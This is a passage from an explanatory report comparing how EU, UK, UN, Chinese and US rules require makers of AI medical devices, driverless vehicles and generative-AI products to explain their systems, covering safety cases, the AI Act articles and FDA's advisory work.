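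Two other items come closer to requiring an explanation of the output, though both apply only "where applicable". The instructions must describe any technical capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must include information that helps the hospital interpret the output. If the X-ray software draws heat maps, the company has to describe them. If it doesn't, the company could argue that reporting its tested performance is enough. A radiologist who knows that 30% of patients who scored above 80 in testing had cancer can interpret a score of 85 without knowing which parts of the image produced it.

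MDCG reads the Act more strictly, treating explainability as a binding obligation and saying makers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI. But its guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The company's reading fits the wording better, since the Act would hardly need "where applicable" if every system had to explain its outputs. A hospital could still object that a bare score with no tested meaning fails Article 13, and it would probably be right.

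A technical standard could settle what "sufficiently transparent" means, because systems built to an official European standard are presumed to comply with the Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date.

### Article 14: a person who can overrule the system

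Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name.

The radiologist with the X-ray software can look at the image and reject the score, so the product easily meets the formal requirement. But awareness of automation bias may not be enough. The clinicians in the Michigan experiment saw heat maps highlighting irrelevant parts of the body and mostly followed the biased model anyway. A warning in the instructions about automation bias would probably have helped less than the heat maps did.

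Software such as IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease without a specialist, is a harder case. The clinic's staff can repeat a photograph or refer a patient regardless of the result, but they cannot judge the retina themselves. The Act partly allows for this by requiring oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. MDCG even advises that a highly autonomous surgical system should not let anyone intervene in a critical part of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

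The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, which brings a form of event record into medicine. After a missed tumour, a log could show which version of the software read the image and what score it gave. But the Act does not list what a medical device has to log, so the record might be much less informative than the one from Uber's car.

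### Article 86: an explanation for the patient

Suppose the X-ray software gives a patient a low score, the hospital sends the patient home, and doctors find the cancer a year later. Article 86 seems to help. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital, not the maker, would owe the explanation.

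However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Diagnostic devices are high-risk through Annex I, which lists product laws, so the patient has no claim under Article 86. EU data protection law gives a separate right to information about the logic of a decision, but mainly for decisions made solely by automated means, and decisions involving a doctor often don't meet that condition.

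Emergency medicine is a partial exception, because Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. Some of these systems are also medical devices, and MDCG advises that Annex I alone should prevail when a device falls under both annexes. That advice was about which assessment procedure applies, but if a court applied the same reasoning to Article 86, patients would lose the right to an explanation in the clearest medical case the article covers.

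Even where the right applies, the explanation concerns the system's role in the decision. A hospital might comply by telling a patient that the software ranked the case as non-urgent, that a nurse agreed, and which symptoms they considered. This is useful because the patient could point out a symptom that nobody recorded. The hospital doesn't have to know why the model produced its ranking.

### One more year, and possibly fewer duties

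The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that device reforms the Commission released on December 16 would also have moved medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as vehicles. Instead, the EU has to write comparable requirements into the product's own rules.

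The European Parliament also backed the move in March 2026, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. Critics objected that devices would keep the high-risk label without its duties. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that patients would have to rely on future legislation and standards with no guaranteed timing or scope, while hospitals were already using the products.

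Negotiators dropped the move on May 7, 2026. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, complained that industrial AI was exempt and medical devices were not. It wanted makers to meet any AI requirements through device law alone. There is some duplication, but less than MedTech Europe suggested, because MDCG had already confirmed that makers can keep a single set of technical documents for both laws.

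The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated July 8. The high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to medical devices from August 2, 2028. A device already on sale by then comes under the rules only if its maker significantly changes its design afterwards. A hospital could therefore still be using a device in 2030 that has never been subject to Articles 13 and 14.

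The Commission may also narrow these duties before they apply. A new paragraph, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets it limit particular duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where a product law gives equivalent protection, and requires it to adopt the necessary acts by August 2, 2027. The Commission would have to explain how a device law that never mentions explainability protects patients equally well, and MDCG has written that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. But Article 13 consists mostly of basis information, much of which device law already requires, so the Commission could plausibly find equivalence for large parts of it.

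Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems. The delay matters more for explanations than she acknowledges, because makers of diagnostic devices don't have to meet Article 13 for another 20 months.

The move to Section B could also return, because the device reforms of December 2025 are still going through Parliament. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states' governments must also agree to the text.

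### Britain's Project Glass Box

Britain's medical device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU directives. They do not mention explainability. They put some medical software in the lowest risk class, where the maker declares its own compliance and no outside body reads its explanation.

The MHRA announced Project Glass Box in October 2022, as part of a programme to reform the rules for medical software. The project was meant to produce guidance, not legislation. Its premise was that existing requirements did not adequately consider whether people can interpret an AI device, and how this affects safety and effectiveness. That is a better starting point than asking whether a model is explainable in the abstract, because a regulator can test whether doctors interpret an output correctly.

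The most visible result on this subject is the transparency principles MHRA published with FDA and Health Canada in June 2024. They recommend disclosing a model's logic only when it is available. MHRA does not appear to have issued separate Glass Box guidance. A maker in Britain therefore has general advice to communicate clearly, but no official method for showing that users can interpret its product.

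In September 2025, MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, to advise it on a new framework. The commission took evidence from December 2025 to February 2026, including on how to divide responsibility between makers, hospitals and clinicians. Explanations matter to that question because it is hard to blame a doctor for accepting an output they had no way to check. The commission's recommendations were due in 2026 and would bind makers only once the government or MHRA had turned them into rules.

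### The four jurisdictions compared

As of December 2026, none of the four jurisdictions has device law that generally requires a diagnostic product to explain individual outputs. The binding duties cover basis information, while more probing questions about the model itself come from guidance and questionnaires.

| Jurisdiction | What to explain | To whom | Legal force | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
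| United States: exempt software | Basis of the recommendation | Health professional | Binding condition of the exemption | December 2016 |
| United States: devices | Test results and, for some types, development data | Users | Binding special controls, set for each device type | 2018 for retinal software, 2024 for sepsis software |
| China | Factors that affect an opaque model's performance; preferably its link to medical knowledge | Reviewers, with limits and warnings for users | Non-binding guideline | March 2022 |
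| EU: device law | Purpose, performance and risks | Notified body and users | Binding | May 2021 |
| EU: notified bodies' questionnaire | Choice of model, causal basis, users' reliance | Notified body | Non-binding | November 2024 |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Whatever a hospital needs to interpret and oversee the system | Hospital and the people overseeing the system | Binding, but the Commission may limit it | August 2028 |
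| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision | Affected person | Binding, but not for most diagnostic devices | In practice, December 2027 |
| Britain | Development, performance and, when available, logic | Users | Non-binding principles | June 2024 |

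## 2024 to 2026: Driverless vehicle rules adopt the safety case

Makers of medical AI mostly have to supply test results and information for users. Between 2024 and 2026, regulators of driverless vehicles settled on a more ambitious requirement, the safety case, in which the maker argues that its vehicle is acceptably safe and supports each step of the argument with evidence. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for automated driving systems in general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft emphasised the safety case instead of prescribing a single measure of performance. Makers will have to make a safety case for the whole vehicle, but regulators are still working out what makers should explain about the AI inside it.

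### Why test driving is not enough

The most obvious way to show that a driverless car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. But deaths are rare per mile. In 2024, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven on US roads, so even a driverless fleet with no deaths would have to cover a very large number of miles to show that it does better.

Suppose the fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently of one another, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To rule out a rate as high as r with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive so far that this chance falls to 5%:

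e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

At the US death rate, n is about 250 million miles, or about 395 million if one person dies along the way. The distance is much longer if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. A fleet that was truly 20% safer would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving that it was safer at all, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

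Waymo's own crash analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June. That would be just enough to compare its fatality rate with the national rate if its fleet had been in no fatal crashes. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. An analyst has to decide whether to count such a death, which no driver in the Waymo could have prevented. The national rate also includes fast rural roads, which are deadlier than the city streets where Waymo mostly operates.

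Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage supports a firmer conclusion about them. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if the company chose a somewhat favourable comparison group, that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The death rate is probably lower too, but this isn't proven, since fatal crashes may have different causes.

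These miles accumulated too late to inform the decision about whether to allow the cars on the road, and they span many versions of the software. A UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model as a new version that the maker has to validate again. If mileage were the only evidence, the count would restart at zero with every update. In practice, much of the old evidence still applies, but somebody has to argue which parts do and why.

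HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), a study for Britain's transport department that began with low-speed vehicles, advised against using a longer list of tests instead of a safety case, because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. The EU had given a similar reason, the complexity of automated driving, for requiring documents as well as tests in its 2022 rules, according to EUR-Lex.

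### A pedestrian crossing at night

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that a car is acceptably safe on city streets, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. One narrower claim might be that the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians at night.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On lit streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops before reaching a pedestrian who is crossing at least 40 metres ahead |
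| Argument | The car detects such a pedestrian while still 40 metres away and needs 31 metres to stop on a wet road, so it has 9 metres to spare |
| Evidence on stopping | Tests on a wet track, in which the car began braking within half a second of detection and slowed by at least 4 metres per second squared |
| Evidence on detection | 3,000 recorded night crossings, in all of which the car detected the pedestrian in time |
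| Conditions | The street lights work and the cameras are clean; the car checks both and stops driving itself if either check fails |

An assessor could verify the stopping distance on a track in an afternoon. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels 7 metres in the half second before braking and another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 4) = 24 metres while braking, for a total of 31 metres.

The evidence on detection is weaker. By the same formula, 3,000 crossings without a miss show only that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. A large fleet might meet 10,000 such crossings in a night, so a miss rate just below this limit would mean nearly ten misses every night. The maker would have to extend the argument, perhaps by adding a second sensor or simulating many more crossings. The assessor should also check what kinds of pedestrians the 3,000 crossings included. If none of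 them was pushing a bicycle, the evidence does not cover a person like Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing one when Uber's test car killed her in Tempe.

These gaps would be harder to see in a bare list of test results, because the reader would not know what each result was supposed to establish. But the maker writes the argument and has an incentive to find it convincing, and it may never think of the bicycle. The detection evidence also shows only how often the network recognises people, not how it recognises them.

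A full safety case for a vehicle contains a very large number of such chains. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposed that the regulator receive a safety case report, because complete safety cases might be impractical to scrutinise. That is realistic, but the weak step in an argument could easily be in a part that the maker left out of the report.

### The legal status of the UN rules

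The UN forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also for countries outside that arrangement, including the United States and China.

Regulation 185 was still not law in December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month. The United Nations notified member countries of the regulation on July 30, and they have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. It will not bind a country that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply the regulation on that date.

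The global regulation already exists, but no company has to follow it until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

### What a maker has to show

Both texts require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's co-chair from Japan explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

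The most detailed public criticism comes from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the US. It supported adoption of the global regulation but objected to much of the January 2026 draft, including the comparison with a careful human driver, which it considers impossible to measure at present. Under draft UN guidance, makers are asked to explain how they define this driver, and no approach is presumed better than another. A maker could use crash data from real drivers or a model of how a good driver behaves, so two companies could both meet the standard by comparing their vehicles with quite different drivers.

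The maker needs a **safety management system**, which is a set of procedures for finding and handling risks, including those from suppliers, throughout the driving system's life. For the night crossing, these procedures would specify who investigates when a test driver reports a late detection, and who can delay a software release. The Alliance objects that regulating a company's processes does not guarantee any minimum level of performance. That is true, since a company with excellent procedures can still build a bad car, but the Tempe investigators named Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor to the crash, so the procedures are worth examining.

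**Credible simulation.** The maker has to combine simulation with tests on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible. The draft extended this requirement to the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools, which the Alliance called extremely prescriptive. For the night crossing, the simulator mainly needs to show a dark coat under a street lamp as the real camera would record it. If the simulated images are too clear, even a million successful simulated crossings are weak evidence of safety. The maker could stage the same crossings on a track and in the simulator. An assessor would learn more from comparing the results than from the engineers' qualifications.

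In the safety case, the maker describes the system and its safety concept, then sets out claims, arguments and evidence, much as in the example above. An independent reviewer must examine it, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company. The Alliance would like to allow reviewers from a separate part of the company, who would know the system better than outsiders but would be criticising their own employer.

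**Audit and assessment.** Under the regulations, authorities audit the safety management system, assess the safety case and may run their own confirmatory tests. The Alliance points out that the draft did not specify how often audits would take place, how long an assessment could last or how a maker could appeal. It also argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. The Alliance would benefit from lighter review, but some governments have admitted to a similar lack of technical capacity with AI.

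**Monitoring in service.** After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. The draft set thresholds for these, such as an injury needing medical attention or damage requiring a tow. The Alliance complained that the injury threshold could cover a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

According to the Alliance, the reports must also give root causes, and this comes closest to requiring an output explanation. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at night because its camera system missed her. The maker could name the missed detection as the root cause, or the authority could insist on knowing why the system missed her. The maker can usually establish the missed detection from the event record, but explaining it may require research on the model. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicitly linking root-cause findings to corrective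 action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If countries agree, a shallow account of the cause would become riskier for the maker, because the authority could see whether the correction had worked.

The text also has ordinary drafting faults. Britain has identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, and terms such as "area of operation" that are not defined. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

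### What the UN rules contain about AI

The rules cover AI mostly by implication. The draft global regulation included a statement on the use of AI. Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers sought to clarify it in December 2025, according to the title of their paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). But the forum left requirements specific to end-to-end AI, in which one trained model does all the driving, to a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029.

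A separate interpretation document is meant to help makers and authorities apply the rules consistently. It gives guidance and examples "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The summary lists topics such as failures, users, simulation and safety cases, but not AI. The document is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

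The forum had published more specific advice in June 2024. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it recommended that makers validate AI systems before deployment and seek certification again for any update that would significantly change a certified function. The advice is not binding, and neither recommendation concerns how a model reaches its decisions.

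In a safety case, the maker has to justify a neural network's behaviour as it would any other component's. As under the earlier approval rules, much depends on whether the assessor asks for the training data or accepts the 3,000 successful crossings as sufficient evidence.

### China, Britain and the European Union

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721, on the same day that the UN sent out Regulation 185. The Chinese standard covers driving systems that need a person ready to take over (Level 3) and systems that do not (Level 4). It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

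The Chinese standard is more detailed than the UN's global regulation, for example on emergencies. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. Under the UN rules, the maker has more freedom to define the response and justifies it in the safety case. An inspector can check the Chinese manoeuvre on a track without judging a maker's argument, though a fixed manoeuvre may suit some roads badly.

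Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and regulating vehicles in use. It holds vehicles to a similar standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which would be relevant to conduct like Cruise's after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to draw on the UN rules for its technical requirements. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, which was still pending as of July 2026.

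The EU's AI Act affects vehicles only indirectly, through future EU vehicle rules. The Act therefore gives a city that runs driverless buses no right to the kind of instructions that hospitals should receive with AI devices from August 2028.

### The United States

US regulators helped to write the global regulation, but they cannot easily adopt it. Federal safety standards must be objective and concern vehicle performance. The Alliance argues that a requirement to write a document does not qualify, so NHTSA would have to put safety cases into a separate kind of regulation, as it does with record-keeping. It also argues that NHTSA has no legal power to review vehicles before they go on sale, which would mean the agency could audit a safety case later but not delay a launch because of it.

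Federal plans have since moved towards voluntary measures. In 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme for overseeing automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026). On July 31 the agency asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs for a year, so final guidance is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Congress could act sooner, as Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports numerous bills that could create a federal framework.

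The Alliance also warns about lawsuits. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and an honest safety case records doubts. If an engineer wrote that detection is less reliable when a pedestrian wears black, and a pedestrian later died, the family's lawyer would read that sentence to the jury. The Alliance wants such analyses protected from use as admissions. Without that protection, companies may write safety cases that conceal uncertainty, but granting it could deprive injured people of some of their best evidence.

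California can still refuse or suspend a permit, so it can demand an explanation before a driverless car enters service. Besides the proposed change to its disengagement reports, the state has allowed police since July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Authorities that do not know how to audit AI

The usefulness of a safety case depends on who checks it. In November 2024, Britain told the UN forum that several vehicle regulations already required assessments of safety-critical systems, but that the UN had no framework for assessing the AI inside them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024). The US advised going slowly. The international vehicle makers' association, OICA, did not want a new group to add requirements on top of countries' existing general AI laws.

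According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), a summary of a March 2025 proposal by Britain and Germany, makers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but the officials who had to approve them lacked a "frame of reference" for auditing how the makers had developed that AI. The same authorities had been approving automated lane keeping since 2021. Those approvals weren't necessarily unsafe, because the authorities could test the cars and examine the safety design, but they had no agreed way to judge whether a maker had trained its models properly.

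The forum set up a working group on AI, this time with US support, originally to write a best-practice guide. By March 2026 the plan had shrunk to a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026). The European Commission questioned whether the new terms still met the needs of some countries. Sweden accepted them but noted that somebody would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI, the reason the group was created.

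The group has made more progress on listing what can go wrong. Its April 2026 catalogue, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, contains 23 risks from the specification of a model to its use on the road. They include:

- black-box behaviour;
- data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data;
- distribution shift, in which the road differs from the training data;
- insufficient test coverage;
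- concept drift, in which the world changes after training, for instance because electric scooters become common.

For each risk, the catalogue lists standards or laws that may help manage it. Makers and suppliers submitted a shorter list of 14 risks. Britain proposed adding six organisational risks, such as a lack of independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it. The May draft of the reference document had a category for risks to the whole system, including poor documentation and governance, and kept black-box behaviour among the model risks.

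The catalogue lists black-box behaviour as a risk but does not oblige a maker to reduce it. An assessor can now use the catalogue to ask how the maker has dealt with each item, which the authorities could not do in 2025.

In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested regulating the manufacturer's organisation instead of the model. Under its proposal, described by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer would run an "AI management system" covering its data, development, testing and updates. This would avoid special tests for AI and new approvals for each model update, which would suit companies that retrain often. Authorities already audit cybersecurity in a similar way. However, an authority that approves the process instead of each model might miss an update that makes the car worse at detecting pedestrians in the dark.

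### When one network does all the driving

End-to-end systems make the safety case harder to write. The argument about the night crossing includes the claim that the car detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, which a maker can test separately from braking. If a network doesn't output detections, the maker has to argue directly from images to behaviour, using crossings in which the car stopped as evidence. When a test fails, the maker can't easily tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected her and responded badly. Retraining to fix the fault could also change how the car behaves at junctions or in rain, so the maker would have to repeat tests unrelated to pedestrians.

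Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that people have limited insight into how end-to-end systems make decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find root causes. It also acknowledged the systems' advantages, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on expensive detailed maps. Japan proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules.

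Such requirements would test the forum's commitment to technology neutrality, the principle that rules should set results and let manufacturers choose the technology. The terms for the second phase of work require proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral". In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads the university's research on safe autonomy, praised the 2026 rules for taking this approach. The case for neutrality is strong, because a rule that required a readable list of detected objects would favour older designs even if an end-to-end car hit fewer people.

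By contrast, the International Transport Forum's 2025 report on AI and regulation called for explainable AI in automated vehicles. The main argument for requiring explanations is that crash statistics can show that a car is safe on average long before they reveal a rare and dangerous weakness. If a regulator learns why a car failed once, it can ask where else the same failure might happen. But experience in medicine suggests that regulators would gain little if makers could comply just by adding heat maps.

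The two positions are easier to reconcile if the regulator requires an answer and leaves the method open. After a serious failure, it could require any maker to show that it has found the cause and that its correction works in similar situations. A maker with separate detection and planning stages could start from the car's log. A maker with an end-to-end network could replay the scene in simulation, changing the pedestrian's coat, the lighting and the bicycle one at a time, until it found what made the car fail to stop. The authority could then test that finding, though it would not show how the network works. This method depends on the car behaving in the replay as it did on the road, so Japan's concern about reproducibility would have to be resolved first.

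## 2024 to 2026: What general-purpose models and their developers must explain

Unlike an end-to-end driving network, which only drives, a general-purpose language model can draft a contract, write software and discuss a patient's insulin. Companies have begun to build medical products on such models, and FDA authorises each product separately for a stated use. The developers of the underlying models are subject to different laws, most of which have applied only since 2025.

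### What FDA's advisers recommended

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee gives the agency non-binding advice. Its first meeting, in November 2024, was about generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. FDA had not yet authorised a device that used generative AI, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The makers of these products often build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. They may know little about the training data, and the other company may change the model at any time. FDA (2024) therefore asked the committee what the agency should see before authorisation, what users need to know, and how anyone could monitor a device that sends its queries to a consumer AI service.

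Most of the advice concerned basis information and test results. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted makers to describe the device's use, data, guardrails and known ways of failing. It also wanted error rates, including how often the model makes things up, and a measure of whether the model gives the same answer twice. The committee was much less demanding about reasons. It said makers should explain how the model reached its output "when available", and evaluations should cover explainability "to the extent possible". The three regulators had attached a similar condition to explaining a model's logic five months earlier.

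The committee was firmer that users should learn what information the device had used. For a language model, this could be more helpful than a stated reason. If a tool summarises a patient's records and shows that it used the clinic letters but not the laboratory results, a doctor knows to check the laboratory results.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the committee's November 2025 discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot to treat adults with major depression, who would use it alone at home. The committee's advice covered clinical trials, monitoring, plans for a crisis, and a label stating that the chatbot is not a human therapist. Several members thought the label could usefully identify the foundation model. The advice did not include explaining the chatbot's replies. Such an explanation would probably do little for a patient in distress,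 but it might greatly help a clinician trying to understand why a conversation went badly. To help with that, the committee wanted the prescriber to have information about how the patient had used the device.

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that two speakers from MIT went further at the public hearing. They urged FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test the models, for instance with simulated crises. This is close to the access that Bordt and colleagues recommend for examiners, but the committee's advice does not include it.

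The FDA has not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of AI devices in September and found none.

### A language model that does not choose the dose

FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model to communicate with patients. UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, received 510(k) clearance on December 23, 2025, and the company announced the clearance six months later. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc describes the product as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models.

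FDA's public summary for UpDoc, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, never mentions a language model and refers only to a "Conversation Service". It does explain how the product divides the work. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, by text or through a connected meter. A program then computes the dose from the clinician's rule. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes this design as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol.

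Suppose the clinician's rule is to add two units if the average of three morning readings is above 130 (the numbers are invented). A patient reports 115, 120 and 125. The average is 120, so the dose stays the same, and anyone can check why. The device can give a complete output explanation for the dose even though nobody can explain the language model.

The remaining risk is in the conversation. If the patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the average rises to almost 132 and the program adds two units that the patient didn't need, even though its calculation is correct. FDA's summary describes usability studies with patients and clinicians, software tests and a hazard analysis, but it gives no rate for such mistakes and marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The confidential submission may contain more.

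In its clearance letter, FDA also accepted a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc's future updates. The plan requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five, none of which is replacing the language model.

Keeping an opaque model out of the decision works well when a clinician can write the decision down as a rule. It wouldn't work for a chatbot therapist, because each reply is a treatment decision.

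Other products may reach patients with less review. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that generative AI products from Cadence Solutions and Limbic have joined TEMPO, an FDA pilot. FDA may let companies in the pilot go without premarket authorisation while they collect and share real-world performance data. Some tools for professionals may not be devices under the clinician-review exemption, and Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that FDA's January 2026 guidance could exempt more of them.

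### Examining the product like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is the best public evidence of how FDA is thinking about these products, but it is not guidance, even in draft, and FDA states that it does not communicate what the agency expects from applicants.

According to RAPS, FDA thinks a language model may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the agency's usual method of testing a representative sample. Medical schools likewise cannot test doctors on every patient they might meet. FDA therefore suggests examining the device much as an authority would examine a doctor, first with standard tests and then by observing it in more realistic settings.

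Innolitics lists ten proposed elements for the standard tests, including recognising an emergency, staying within the device's permitted scope, getting doses right for a patient's weight, and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. None tests whether the device explains its own reasons correctly, but one treats false confidence as a safety failure. A doctor may find a reliable "I'm not sure" more useful than an explanation, because it shows which answers need checking.

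The later stages begin with testing on past patients' records and end with a prospective trial. "Shadow deployment" comes between them: the device runs on real cases, but its outputs are hidden from the people giving care. FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

The most contested idea is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this, because a trial before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued against it at the November 2025 hearing, warning that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that this would be especially risky in mental health. Both points are sound,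 so the amount of uncertainty FDA accepts should probably depend on how bad an undetected failure would be. A monthly review is soon enough to find an error in a summary of a skin condition, but too late for a missed suicide threat.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA would evaluate the finished device and hold its maker responsible for it. The foundation model's developer could choose to give FDA a confidential file on the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its failures in health care and its update policy. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. In asking for comments, FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that generative AI is moving past the point where anyone can "see completely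 under the hood".

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Unless FDA changes its policy, a company whose model is used in a medical device does not have to explain that model to the agency.

### Utah lets software prescribe

States regulate who may prescribe drugs, and Utah has used this power to let software prescribe them. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

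Becker's Hospital Review describes two main safeguards. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and doctors review its work in stages:

| Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

None of the reported conditions requires the system to explain why it chose a treatment. Utah limited what the system could do and then checked the results, much as FDA did with its early AI devices.

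The arithmetic used for driverless cars also applies to these reviews. If doctors find no serious mistake in 500 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. Among 10,000 patients, that could still mean up to 60 serious mistakes. The mistakes may also be concentrated in a small group. For instance, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, and the first 500 patients may include few pregnant women. A reviewer would catch such an error more easily with a record of the system's questions and the patient's answers. Although the record would explain nothing about the model, the reviewer could use it to check whether the system had asked about pregnancy.

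### Europe's law and its code of practice

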